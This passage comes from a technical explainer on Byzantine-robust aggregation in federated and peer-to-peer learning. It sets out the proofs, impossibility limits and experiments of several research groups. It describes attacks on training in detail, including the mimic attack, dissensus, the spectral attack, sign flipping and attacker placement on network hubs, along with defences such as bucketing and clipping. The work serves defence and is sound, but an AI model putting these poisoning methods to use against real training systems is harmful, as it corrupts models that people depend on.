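Attackers can exploit lasting differences without sending false values. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, every attacker copies the update of the same honest node. If 20 nodes are honest and five attackers copy one of them, that node's data have 6/25 of the weight instead of 1/20. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content, because they are as plausible as the original. It could discard exact duplicates, but the attackers could evade this by adding a little noise. Momentum doesn't help, because the copied node's past updates are honest too.

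The effect on a median can be much larger than the copied node's share of the weight. In an example from the same paper, each honest node holds +1 or −1 for every parameter, chosen at random. With 25 honest nodes, the coordinate-wise median agrees with any one node on about 58% of the parameters. If five of the 25 are instead attackers that all copy one honest node, the median agrees with that node on about 92%. The attackers do the most harm if they copy a node that differs from the others in the same direction round after round.

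Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with 20 honest nodes and five attackers. In the runs where the honest nodes held different data, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among those nodes, so each held only one or two digits. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Aggregation rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
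|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

With different data, the plain mean did better than every robust rule. It gave the copied node too much weight but still included all the others, whereas Krum used only one node's update at a time. This does not make the plain mean safe against other attacks.

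### What bucketing changes

The last column shows bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, which here averages the updates in random pairs before applying the rule. An honest node with unusual data then contributes to the averages of different groups over time, instead of appearing as an outlier in every round. In a separate test with 20 nodes and attackers that used false labels, Krum almost always selected an attacker without bucketing. With larger groups, its selections were spread more evenly across the nodes.

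Karimireddy and colleagues prove that averaging updates in groups of s reduces the expected squared distance between two honest averages by a factor of s, while the attackers' share can grow by the same factor. Whether grouping helps depends on how the honest values are distributed. In the earlier example, where honest nodes were split evenly between −1 and +1, one attacker could decide the median. If nodes are paired at random, about half of the honest pairs average to 0, so the median of the pair averages can stay at 0 even if a few pairs contain attackers.

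Bucketing can increase the median's error when values are normally distributed. At an attacker weight of 0.1, the median shifts by 0.14σ without bucketing. Averaging in pairs reduces the spread to 0.71σ, but the attackers may then affect 0.2 of the averages, which raises the shift to 0.23σ. However, pairing lowers the limit on the median's error over all distributions from 1.12σ to 0.91σ. Bucketing is therefore more useful against clusters of very different nodes than against normal noise, which momentum already reduces without raising the attackers' share.

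Allouah and colleagues point out that bucketing, which groups updates at random, may fail to narrow the spread of honest updates in a given round even when nobody attacks, and that attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. Their nearest-neighbour mixing avoids random draws, but the mimic attack can still do damage. In tests reported in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), a version of that attack that copies an unusual node with many other updates close to it was often the most damaging of five attacks, whether bucketing or mixing was used.

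Karimireddy and colleagues also combine bucketing with momentum in a convergence theorem. Apart from a term that vanishes faster, the average squared gradient is at most of the order

cαζ² + σ√((cα + 1/n)/T)

where c depends on the aggregation rule. The part that contains the noise σ disappears with more rounds. The part that contains the heterogeneity ζ stays, as it must according to the impossibility proofs.

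The lasting part disappears if honest nodes agree more and more as training approaches the minimum. This can happen in models with enough parameters to fit every honest node's data at once. In terms of the two-part bound on disagreement, G is then zero and only B remains. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to zero gradient in this case if

B² < 1/(60cα)

At an attacker weight of 0.1, this requires B² to be below 0.17 even if c is as low as 1. At the same weight, the threshold from the impossibility proofs, 1/(2 + B²), allows any B² below 8, so the theorem leaves a wide range of B² undecided. Karimireddy and colleagues measured B² on handwritten digits and found that it fell as they widened the network. With larger models, honest workers may therefore disagree less late in training, which would make attacks harder to hide, even though the extra parameters give more room to attacks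 on distance-based rules.

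## Proofs for peer-to-peer networks: weight on each node's connections

In a peer-to-peer network, a node receives updates only from its neighbours, whereas a server receives every node's update in every round. Information from more distant nodes has to pass through other nodes, so a single attacker at a bottleneck between two groups can cut them off from each other. The proofs for this setting therefore need one number for the attackers' weight around each honest node and another for how well the honest nodes are connected without the attackers.

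### Gossip on three nodes

Suppose three hospitals form a row. A has a link to B, and B has a link to C, each of weight 1. In a gossip round, every node moves toward its neighbours:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

This is the weighted average from the first section in another form. Neighbour j's value gets a weight of ηwᵢⱼ, and the node's own value gets the remaining weight. If the hospitals start at 0, 3 and 6 and η is 1/3, A moves to 1, B stays at 3 and C moves to 5. The average stays at 3 because each link shifts the values at its two ends by equal amounts in opposite directions.

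The Laplacian matrix lists the total weight of each node's links on the diagonal and the negative weight of each link elsewhere:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. Each eigenvalue λ has a corresponding pattern of values, which a gossip round multiplies by 1 − ηλ. The pattern for eigenvalue 0 is full agreement, which gossip does not change. The pattern for eigenvalue 1 is (−1, 0, 1), in which the two ends disagree. With η = 1/3, each round shrinks this disagreement by a third.

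The second-smallest eigenvalue, μ₂, is called the algebraic connectivity and determines how quickly the slowest-fading disagreement shrinks. The largest eigenvalue, μ_max, limits the step size η, which the proofs below assume is at most 1/μ_max. If A and C also had a link, both nonzero eigenvalues would be 3, and one round would bring all three hospitals to the average. If B and C lost their link, μ₂ would be 0 and C would receive nothing from the others.

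From here on, μ₂ refers only to the honest nodes and the links among them, because an attacker may not pass messages on faithfully.

### Why the attackers' share of nodes no longer matters

A thousand attackers that reach the honest nodes through one light link can hardly influence them, while one attacker with a heavy link to every honest node can influence them all. The proofs therefore use the neighbour attacker weight, b. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of attackers next to any one honest node.

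The nodes must agree on these weights while attackers are present. In one common scheme, two neighbours tell each other how many links they have, and the link between them gets a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the larger number. An attacker can gain weight by understating its number of links, but as He and colleagues point out, an honest node with nine links never gives any neighbour a weight of more than 1/10. The scheme does not stop an adversary from adding more fake neighbours, which He and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

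### One attacker between two cliques

A clique is a group of nodes that are all linked to each other. He et al. use two cliques joined by a single link to show how little weight an attacker needs. Each node holds a value of 0 or 1, and the goal is to compute the average of the honest nodes' values.

All nodes in clique A hold 0. Two links lead out of A, one apparently to a clique of the same size whose nodes all hold 0, and the other to a clique whose nodes all hold 1. One of these two cliques is real, and the other is a single attacker imitating a clique. The honest average is 0 if the clique at 1 is fake and 0.5 if the clique at 0 is fake. The nodes in A receive the same messages either way, so the value they settle on is off by at least 0.25 in at least one of the two cases.

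With a server, the same argument works only if the attackers have enough weight to match a group of honest nodes. Here the attacker needs one link to each clique. With ten nodes per clique, it holds 2 of the network's 93 links. With a hundred, it holds 2 of 9,903, and the error is still 0.25. The links inside the cliques don't help because the attacker only has to match the one honest link between the cliques.

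### Clipping around a node's own value

ClippedGossip, the rule of He and colleagues, is centered clipping with each node's own parameters as the reference point and a radius τᵢ for each node:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ + Clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ))

Clipping is most useful where a single link joins two cliques. With ten nodes per clique, the node at each end of that link receives messages from nine neighbours in its own clique and one in the other. If the cliques hold different data, a median or a trimmed mean can discard the one outside message in every round, so the cliques may never agree even when nobody attacks. Clipping instead keeps a scaled-down version of that message.

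The guarantee uses a measure γ of how well the honest nodes hold together. It is the share of their disagreement that one round of plain gossip is certain to remove, so it is 0 if the honest nodes fall into separate parts and 1 if they all have equal links to one another. Let V be the variance of the honest values. After one round of clipped gossip, their mean squared distance from the old honest average is at most

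(1 − γ + c√δ_max)² · V

where δ_max is b as a share of the node's total weight and c is a constant. The bound promises progress only if c√δ_max is smaller than γ, or in other words if

δ_max/γ² < 1/c²

The same ratio appears in the training theorem: after many rounds, the average squared gradient is at most on the order of δ_maxζ²/γ², where ζ again measures heterogeneity. If a network has a tenth of the connectivity, the same bound allows only a hundredth of the attacker weight.

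Adding links helps for the same reason. In the example with two cliques of ten nodes, He and colleagues report that one more random link between the cliques raises γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. If δ_max stays the same, this makes δ_max/γ² about 3.4 times smaller.

The proof requires δ_max to be at most γ²/10,240, so even when every node is linked to every other, it covers only about one attacker in 10,000 nodes. He and colleagues write that better inequalities would tighten this bound, and that the rule withstands many more attackers in practice. But they also write that clipping "provably ensures robustness" when γ is 0.35 and attackers hold 10%. In that case δ_max/γ² is 0.82, while the proof allows only about 0.0001.

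The radius in the theorem is also hard to compute in practice, because it depends on the node's distances from its honest neighbours, and the node doesn't know which ones are honest. He and colleagues suggest computing it from the nearest neighbours instead, but they have no proof for that version.

The ratio δ_max/γ² also depends on how fast the nodes move toward their neighbours' values. If every node halves the weight it gives each neighbour and adds the difference to its own weight, δ_max halves. In a sparse network γ usually halves too, so the ratio doubles even though the links and the attackers are the same.

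### Robust summation

A condition without this flaw comes from Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, who keep the gossip formula but replace its sum with a robust rule F. For each neighbour j, let zⱼ be the difference xᵢ − xⱼ. F is a robust summation with constant ρ if, whenever the attackers around the node have a total weight of at most b,

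‖F − Σ wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρb · Σ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²

where both sums run over the honest neighbours only. The constant ρ plays the part that κ plays for a server. The difference is that κ multiplies the spread of the honest updates around their own average, while ρ multiplies their spread around the node itself. A node can trust its own value, and a server has no such fixed point.

For example, a node at 0 might have honest neighbours at 1, 1, 2 and 3 and one attacking neighbour, with every link of weight 1. The honest neighbours pull the node upward by a total of 7. The table shows the total pull under three rules.

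| Rule | Attacker sends −100 | Attacker sends −2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −93.0 | 4.1 |
| Trimming: drop the longest difference | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Clipping at the second-longest difference | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Trimming gives exactly the right result against the crude attack, but it makes two errors against the careful one, because it drops the honest 3 and keeps the attacker's −2.9. Gaucher and colleagues prove ρ = 4 for trimming.

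Their clipping rule has ρ = 2. It lowers the radius until the neighbours at or beyond it have a total weight of 2b. Attackers make up at most b of that weight, so honest neighbours make up between b and 2b. The attackers can add an error of at most b times the radius, and clipping removes only the part of each honest neighbour's difference beyond the radius. Together these errors are no larger than the full differences of the clipped honest neighbours. Those neighbours have a total weight of at most 2b, which gives the factor of 2 in ρ.

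If the node could clip honest neighbours with a weight of exactly b, ρ would be 1, but it would have to know which neighbours are honest. The theoretical radius of He and colleagues requires the same knowledge and still gives only ρ = 4.

### When honest nodes outpull the attackers

Gaucher and colleagues prove that a round brings honest nodes closer to their average if

2ρb < μ₂

The proof compares how much gossip repairs with how much attackers can spoil.

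1. Let D be the disagreement across honest links, which is the sum over all links of the weight times the squared difference between the two ends. Without attackers, a round lowers the total squared distance from the average by at least ηD.
2. By the definition of robust summation, the squared errors of all honest nodes add up to at most 2ρbD. The 2 is there because each link counts once at either end.
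3. These errors can raise the total squared distance by at most η · 2ρbD/μ₂.
4. The repair is larger than the damage if 2ρb/μ₂ is below one.

The mean squared distance from the old average then falls by at least a fraction η(μ₂ − 2ρb) each round. The condition is 4b < μ₂ for practical clipping and 8b < μ₂ for trimming. Doubling the weight of every link doubles both sides, so the condition doesn't depend on the unit of weight.

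An attacker can also send no messages, which stops the whole system if honest nodes wait for every neighbour. Gaucher and colleagues let a node proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. In their simplest bound, this rule doubles ρ, and practical clipping then requires 8b < μ₂.

### The limit for every algorithm

No algorithm can guarantee progress on all networks with given values of b and μ₂ once 2b reaches μ₂. The proof uses three cliques of m nodes each. Each node is also linked to k nodes in each of the other two cliques. One clique consists of attackers, and the honest nodes don't know which. Each honest node has k attacking neighbours, so b = k. The two honest cliques together have μ₂ = 2k, so 2b = μ₂.

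Suppose all nodes in the first clique hold x, and they receive x from the second clique and y from the third. If the third clique is attacking, all honest nodes already hold x, so an algorithm guaranteed to bring them closer to their average must leave them at x. Nodes in the first clique must therefore stay at x whenever they receive these values.

Now suppose the first clique holds x and the second holds y, and both are honest. The attackers in the third clique send x to the first clique and y to the second. Each honest clique sees one other clique that agrees with it and one that doesn't, so neither may change its value, and the honest nodes never agree.

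Each honest node can have any number of honest neighbours. For example, with m = 100 and k = 1, each has 100 honest neighbours and one attacking neighbour, and the algorithm still fails. Attackers are a third of the nodes in this network, whereas He and colleagues' network has one attacker among any number of honest nodes. In both networks, the attackers match the honest links across the narrowest point.

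Because of this limit, no robust summation can have a ρ below 1. Practical clipping is within a factor of two of the limit, and Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a rule can reach it without information about which nodes are honest.

### From one third to zero

In a complete network where h honest nodes and f attackers all have links of weight 1 to one another, the honest nodes have μ₂ = h, and each has f attacking neighbours, so b = f. The limit 2b < μ₂ becomes 2f < h, so attackers must be fewer than one third of all nodes. The limit for practical clipping becomes 4f < h, which keeps attackers below one fifth, and the limit for trimming becomes 8f < h, which keeps them below one ninth.

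The corresponding limit with a server was one half, because the server receives every update. Without one, attackers can send different updates to different nodes. One third is also the classical limit on the share of traitors among generals who must reach agreement.

According to Gaucher and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Wu, Chen and Ling (2023) requires 8b√h ≤ μ₂. On a complete network with 400 honest nodes, this condition allows two attackers, while the guarantee for practical clipping allows 99.

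The arrangement of the links makes a large difference. The next table compares networks of 20 honest nodes whose links all have weight 1.

| Network of 20 honest nodes | Honest links per node | μ₂ | Attacking neighbours per node that rule out any guarantee based on b and μ₂ | Attacking neighbours per node covered by practical clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19 | 20 | 10 or more | up to 4 |
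| Circle, links to the five nearest on each side | 10 | 4.69 | 3 or more | 1 |
| Two cliques of ten, each node linked to one partner in the other clique | 10 | 2 | 1 or more | 0 |
| Two cliques of ten with one link between them | 9 or 10 | 0.17 | 1 or more | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.098 | 1 or more | 0 |

The circle and the two cliques have the same number of links, but only the circle is safe against one attacking neighbour per node. Its links are spread evenly, while most links in the two cliques connect nodes in the same clique.

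In the ring, μ₂ = 2 − 2cos(360°/20), which is about 0.098. One attacking neighbour with a normal link gives 2b = 2, about twenty times the limit. Practical clipping would have a guarantee only if the attacker's link weighed less than 0.025. Larger rings tolerate even less attacker weight, since μ₂ falls to about 0.025 with 40 honest nodes, whereas in a complete network of that size it rises to 40.

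### A failed guarantee is not a failed network

The impossibility theorem shows that every algorithm fails on at least one network with the same b and μ₂ as the ring, but that network need not be the ring itself. These two numbers alone therefore cannot guarantee that an algorithm will work. Gaucher and colleagues say that other properties of a network might justify a higher limit for particular layouts.

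The two numbers leave out a lot. On the ring, b = 1 whether there is one attacker beside a single node or twenty attackers, one beside each node. The theorem treats both cases alike, although the single attacker is surely easier to defend against. He and colleagues likewise believe that an average of the attackers' weights could replace δ_max in their theorem.

μ₂ also depends on where the attackers are. In a ring of 22 nodes with two attackers, the 20 honest nodes form one chain if the attackers are side by side, but two separate chains, with μ₂ = 0, if they are apart. So even an operator who knows the whole network can't calculate μ₂ without assuming where the attackers are. Gaucher and colleagues left open which nodes an adversary should corrupt to gain the most influence. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) studies this question on rings and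 random networks and compares optimised positions with those from an earlier test of a defence.

### Pushing the two halves apart

He and colleagues designed an attack on gossip, called dissensus, in which the attacker works out how strongly a node's honest neighbours pull it and sends a value that pulls equally strongly the other way. Suppose a node at 0 has honest neighbours at 1 and 3, each with a weight of 0.25, so their combined pull is 1. An attacker with a weight of 0.25 cancels this pull by sending −4, and the node stays at 0. An attacker with a weight of 0.1 would have to send −10, which is much farther from the node than either honest neighbour, and clipping would remove most of the effect.

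Against plain gossip, the attack stops every node that has an attacking neighbour from moving. If all honest nodes have one, the honest average doesn't change, because the honest nodes' pulls on one another add up to zero and so do the attackers' responses. But the nodes never agree, because none of them moves, as the first part of the proposition in He et al. shows. The paper's conclusion that the attack has no effect on a fully connected network is therefore true only of the average.

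Dissensus counteracts gossip's reduction of all disagreement, including disagreement that would soon fade anyway. In the two cliques of ten with partner links, one round with η = 1/12, the largest step the proofs allow, removes at least 83% of any disagreement within a clique but only 17% of the disagreement between the cliques. An attacker that wants lasting damage should therefore focus on the disagreement between the cliques.

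The spectral attack of Gaucher and colleagues does this for any network. It uses the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector for μ₂, whose positive and negative entries divide the nodes into two weakly linked halves. For the three hospitals, this vector is (−1, 0, 1) apart from its length. The attackers measure how far the honest values already differ along the vector, then push each node further in the direction of its own half, in proportion to its entry. If C is above A, they push C up and A down and leave B alone. In the two cliques, they push all nodes of one clique up and all nodes of the other down. They choose the length of the push separately for each honest node to avoid losing their influence to clipping or trimming.

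The attack requires knowledge of the whole network and of all honest values, which the standard model of an attacker includes.

### Agreement on the wrong value

With a server, one aggregation gives every node the same model. Gossip may need many rounds to do this, and attackers can shift the honest nodes' average in every round. If 2ρb < μ₂, one round brings the honest nodes closer to the average they had before it. But their average is slightly different after the round, and the guarantee for the next round applies to this new average.

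Gaucher and colleagues bound the total shift. Let q = 2ρb/μ₂, which must be below one, and let g = μ₂/μ_max. Each round multiplies the variance of the honest values by at most 1 − g(1 − q), so the limit on the shift attackers can cause falls from round to round. The total shift is therefore finite, but it can be large. The next table shows the largest total shift the bound allows for practical clipping with the step η = 1/μ_max, in standard deviations of the initial honest values.

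| Network of 20 honest nodes | Attacking neighbours | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Complete | 2 | 0.63 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Complete | 4 | 0.89 | 3.62 | 8.47 |
| Circle, five nearest on each side | 1 | 0.56 | 2.63 | 20.7 |

On the circle, each round is guaranteed to reduce the mean squared error by about 5%. After unlimited rounds, the honest nodes agree completely, but under the bound their shared value could be 20 standard deviations from the correct one. The bound adds up the worst shift from every round as if all the shifts were in the same direction, so the real damage may be much smaller.

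In training, nodes can gossip once or several times between gradient steps. With one round of gossip per step, the final squared gradient in the bound of Gaucher and colleagues is of the order

ζ²/(g²(1 − q)²)

With enough rounds to bring the nodes close to agreement, it is of the order

qζ²/(g(1 − q)²)

(The printed corollary leaves out the last square, but its proof includes it.) Only the second bound goes to zero when there are no attackers. More gossip therefore lowers the guaranteed error despite the accumulated shift, but it requires more messages. Under attack, neither bound goes to zero as long as the honest nodes' data differ.

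### Older conditions: robust graphs

Researchers in control systems, where devices such as sensors must agree on a number, approached the problem by counting attacking neighbours. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a rule in which each node takes a trimmed mean of its neighbourhood, dropping the F highest and F lowest values. F is an assumed bound on the number of attacking neighbours of any honest node, as b is when every link has weight 1.

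The rule works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. In the two cliques with partner links, every node has one neighbour outside its clique, so the network is only 1-robust, while the rule needs a 3-robust network when F = 1. If one clique holds 0 and the other holds 1, every node discards its partner's value as an extreme, and no node ever changes its value, even without an attacker.

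Having many links does not prevent this deadlock. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) gives an example in which the filtering cuts every link between two groups, even though the network has a connectivity of n/2, meaning that half of the nodes would have to be removed to disconnect the rest. According to the survey, the condition can't be relaxed in general, because for every F there is a 2F-robust network on which the rule fails.

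*Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (2013) calls an attacker malicious if it must send the same value to all its neighbours. This restriction makes attackers weaker and allows an exact condition. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness as the necessary and sufficient condition when the whole network contains at most F malicious attackers. The 2013 paper limits the fraction of each node's neighbours that are attackers, rather than their number, and this limit is closer to δ_max.

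On a complete network, the older rule seems to tolerate more attackers than clipping. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) notes that a complete network of n nodes is ⌈n/2⌉-robust, the highest value possible for a network of that size. The older rule therefore tolerates attackers making up just under a quarter of the nodes, compared with a fifth for practical clipping. With 24 nodes, that means five attackers instead of four.

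But the older guarantee restricts the result less. It ensures only that honest nodes agree on some value between their lowest and highest starting values, while training needs a value near the average. If 19 nodes start at 0 and one at 1, agreement on 1 would satisfy the guarantee.

Staying among the honest starting points also takes many more nodes when the values are vectors. Gaucher and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Vaidya that iterative methods need at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes to withstand f attackers with d parameters. With a million parameters, withstanding a single attacker would take at least 1,000,003 nodes. Gaucher and colleagues require only a smaller mean squared distance from the average, so d does not appear in their condition.

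Early methods for peer-to-peer training took their strict network requirements from this literature. He et al. describe two that require every honest node to have at least 2f + 1 neighbours, where f is the number of attackers in the whole network. The honest nodes must also stay connected after losing any f links. This condition excludes two cliques joined by a single link, however far the attackers are from that link. The theorem on clipped gossip covers such a network in principle, but with γ = 0.0154 its proof allows an attacker weight of only about 0.00000002.

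The newer conditions still require many links. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) criticises robust methods for sparse networks because they need the network to be at least 2b-connected, where b is the number of attackers, which is hard to achieve at a large scale. The condition on μ₂ also requires high connectivity. When links have weight 1 and the honest network isn't complete, μ₂ is at most the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split that network. To cover one attacking neighbour per node, practical clipping needs μ₂ above 4, so the honest network must stay connected after losing any four nodes.

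An operator can compute μ₂ quickly for any assumed set of attackers, whereas testing r-robustness directly from its definition means checking every pair of non-overlapping groups of nodes. A network of only 20 nodes has about 1.7 billion such pairs. Faster estimates exist, but *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* describes them as too loose for many networks.

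## Simulation experiments: where training breaks

In a simulation, researchers run both the honest nodes and the attackers, so they know which is which and can measure the damage. If an attack ruins training at an attacker weight of 0.3, the aggregation rule can fail at 0.3, at least on that task, but if training survives, researchers know only that the attacks they tried did not work. An observed breaking point is therefore an upper limit on the true one, because a better attack might have broken the same rule at a lower attacker weight.

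Trimming rules can easily look safer than they are because they remove crude attacks completely. Gaucher and colleagues warn that a badly designed attack on a trimming rule does not affect training, so they tuned each attack in their experiments for maximum damage.

Experiments also define failure differently from the theorems, which define breakdown as unbounded error. No finite run can show unbounded error, so in an experiment a rule has failed when the model is too inaccurate to be useful.

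### One digit per node

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues varied the attacker weight in experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They used a tenth of the collection and gave each of ten honest nodes the images of a single digit. They trained a logistic regression model, which scores each digit by a weighted sum of the pixels, for 500 rounds. Adding one to nine attackers gave attacker weights from 0.09 to 0.47. The attackers used sign flipping, which reverses the sign of a gradient so that training increases the loss instead of reducing it.

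The server used the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, each after nearest-neighbour mixing. No runs omitted mixing, so the sweep doesn't show how much it helped. All four rules failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the nodes. According to the paper's appendix, they failed slightly before one quarter. The two statements differ by one attacker, since three attackers are 23% of the nodes in this design and four are 29%.

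A rough calculation shows how such a simple attack can succeed. Suppose every attacker sends the negative of the honest average, at a stage of training when that average is small compared with the spread of the honest updates. Honest updates based on different digits are far apart, and the attackers' shared update is near the middle of them. It is therefore closer to each honest update than most other honest updates are, so mixing includes every attacker's update in every average.

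With four attackers among fourteen nodes, each average covers ten updates, six honest and four from attackers, so it keeps about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the honest gradient. With five attackers, the honest and attacker updates cancel, and with six the model moves backwards. Each average also leaves out four honest nodes, and the resulting error can be larger than the remaining fifth of the gradient. Plain averaging would have kept (10 − 4)/14, or 0.43, of the gradient with four attackers.

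Training succeeded at a higher attacker weight in another test by Allouah and colleagues. Seven honest nodes each held one data point from a small regression dataset, and there were three attackers, giving an attacker weight of 0.3. The server used mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Over 40,000 steps, training converged under sign flipping, the mimic attack and the attacks of Baruch and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, although attacks slowed it down. Every node's loss included the same penalty on large parameters, so the honest nodes' objectives partly agreed. This may be part of the reason the rule worked.

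### When the plain mean does better

In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) tested eight schemes under five attacks. The schemes included Krum, the trimmed mean, centered clipping, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. Each scheme kept high accuracy in some cases but not all. The researchers' own scheme, which clips updates and then sorts them into clusters, withstood most attacks when the nodes had similar data. When the data differed, the accuracy of all eight schemes fell significantly, and some failed even without attackers.

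One of the five attacks is based on the work of Xie and colleagues. Every attacker sends −ε times the honest average, so the plain mean becomes

1 − (1 + ε)α

times the honest average. Li and colleagues tried two values of ε. With ε = 0.5 and an attacker weight of 0.4, the factor is 0.4, so a plain mean slows training down but still moves the model in the right direction. The same weak attack can reverse the direction of several robust rules. With ε = 100, the plain mean reverses as soon as attackers hold about 1% of the weight, but updates that long are much easier for a robust rule to remove.

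This is a reason to test every rule against weak attacks as well as strong ones. Testing only strong attacks would make the robust rules look better than the mean in every respect.

Every node took part in every round of these runs, so the results don't account for the risk that a random sample of nodes contains too many attackers.

### Two cliques and no attacker

In peer-to-peer networks, robust rules can fail without attackers because of how the links are arranged. He et al. trained on MNIST with nodes in two cliques joined by a single link. One clique held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9, so a node could learn the other clique's digits only from updates that crossed the link.

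The trimmed mean and the geometric median reached only about 50% accuracy in the first clique, the score of a model that recognises five of the ten digits. MOZI, in which each node tests its neighbours' models on its own data and keeps those that do well, also reached only about 50%. A model trained on other digits does badly in this test even if its sender is honest. Clipped gossip was as accurate as plain gossip.

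He and colleagues then tried two remedies on the rules that had failed:

| Remedy | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | MOZI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Bucketing | above 50% | about 1 point better | almost unchanged |
| One more link between the cliques | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Both | above 50% | above 50% | above 50% |

An extra link doesn't help by itself because messages from the other clique are still a small minority at each node, so the rules still discard them.

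The problem remained when the two cliques had similarly distributed data, though measuring accuracy only within each clique would have missed it. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean and the geometric median produced models with over 80% accuracy when He and colleagues averaged the parameters within a clique. Accuracy fell below 30% when they averaged the parameters over all nodes. Each clique had trained a good model, but the two models had drifted so far apart that their average was useless.

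### Attackers in peer-to-peer networks

He and colleagues also varied the neighbour attacker weight δ_max and the connectivity γ in a task where nodes only had to agree on an average. The median and the trimmed mean had large errors even with few attackers and good connectivity. The error of clipped gossip rose almost in proportion to δ_max/γ², the ratio in their theorem, and followed that ratio more closely than it followed δ_max or γ alone.

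They then trained models on MNIST in two small networks with two attackers each, giving the honest nodes different data. One network had ten honest nodes and some random links, and the other had nine honest nodes in a grid whose edges wrap around. Clipped gossip did best under all four attacks, followed by the geometric median. In the two-clique network, clipped gossip became much less accurate as He and colleagues raised the weight of attackers that used dissensus, the attack that cancels the pull of honest neighbours. At high attacker weights, averaging the models over all nodes gave worse results than averaging them within each clique, which suggests that the cliques had stopped influencing each other.

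In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues retested a practical version of clipped gossip with a stronger attack. Their network had two cliques of 13 honest nodes, with each node also linked to eight nodes in the other clique. They gave each honest node between one and eleven attacking neighbours. The honest network has an algebraic connectivity μ₂ of 16, so their theorem rules out a guarantee for any algorithm when honest nodes have eight or more attacking neighbours. The theorem's proof uses this same honest network, so the limit applies directly.

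They compared four rules: trimming, their own practical clipping, clipped gossip with a radius that nodes can compute, and iterative outlier scissors, a method by Wu, Chen and Ling that repeatedly removes outliers. In the MNIST runs, for every rule except practical clipping, the spectral attack, which pushes the two halves of a network apart, was more disruptive than dissensus or the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Practical clipping was highly resilient. The earlier result for clipped gossip by He and colleagues therefore depended on which attacks they tried.

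A simplified case shows when trimming and practical clipping fail. Suppose all nodes in one clique hold 0 and all nodes in the other hold 1. Eight of each node's honest neighbours then pull it toward the other clique with a strength of 1 each, and the other twelve don't pull it at all.

- Trimming drops the longest differences, one for each attacking neighbour. With three attackers, it drops three honest pulls and keeps five. The attackers can pull the other way with a combined strength of almost 3, which leaves a net pull of about 2. With four attackers, the net pull is about 0, and the cliques never agree.
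- With b attackers, practical clipping sets its radius at the 2b-th longest difference. With four attackers, that is the eighth longest, which is 1, so the net pull is at least 8 − 4 = 4. With five attackers, it is the tenth longest. If the attackers send each node its own value, only eight differences are longer than zero, so the radius is zero and no node moves.

| Rule | Attacking neighbours covered by the guarantee | Number that stops agreement in this example | Number that rules out any guarantee |
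|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | up to 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Practical clipping | up to 3 | 5 | 8 |

Gaucher and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the theory correctly predicts the order of the rules' breaking points and that some existing rules fail before the theoretical limit. Both conclusions agree with the example. Their MNIST training was harder to disrupt than the example because the nodes' data differed only moderately. Each clique of 13 nodes probably had examples of every digit, so its model could be accurate even with almost no information from the other clique.

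The evidence from training is weaker than the evidence from averaging, because Gaucher and colleagues used only one random seed for each training experiment but six for each averaging experiment.

### Attackers on the hubs

The same number of attackers can do far more damage in well-chosen positions. In *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel trained a small neural network on MNIST with 128 nodes, each with its own 250 images. Every node aggregated its neighbours' models with Krum or the geometric median. The attackers sent random numbers as their parameters, a crude and uncoordinated attack.

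In one type of network, called scale-free, new nodes prefer to connect to nodes that already have many links, so a few hubs emerge. With random placement, Krum's accuracy fell from 95% without attackers to 87% when attackers were 30% of the nodes. At 60%, it was 12%, close to guessing. Placing the attackers on the nodes with the most links gave the following accuracies:

| Share of nodes that attack, starting with the largest hubs | Krum | Geometric median |
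|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 15% | 89% | 89% |
| 25% | 5% | 15% |

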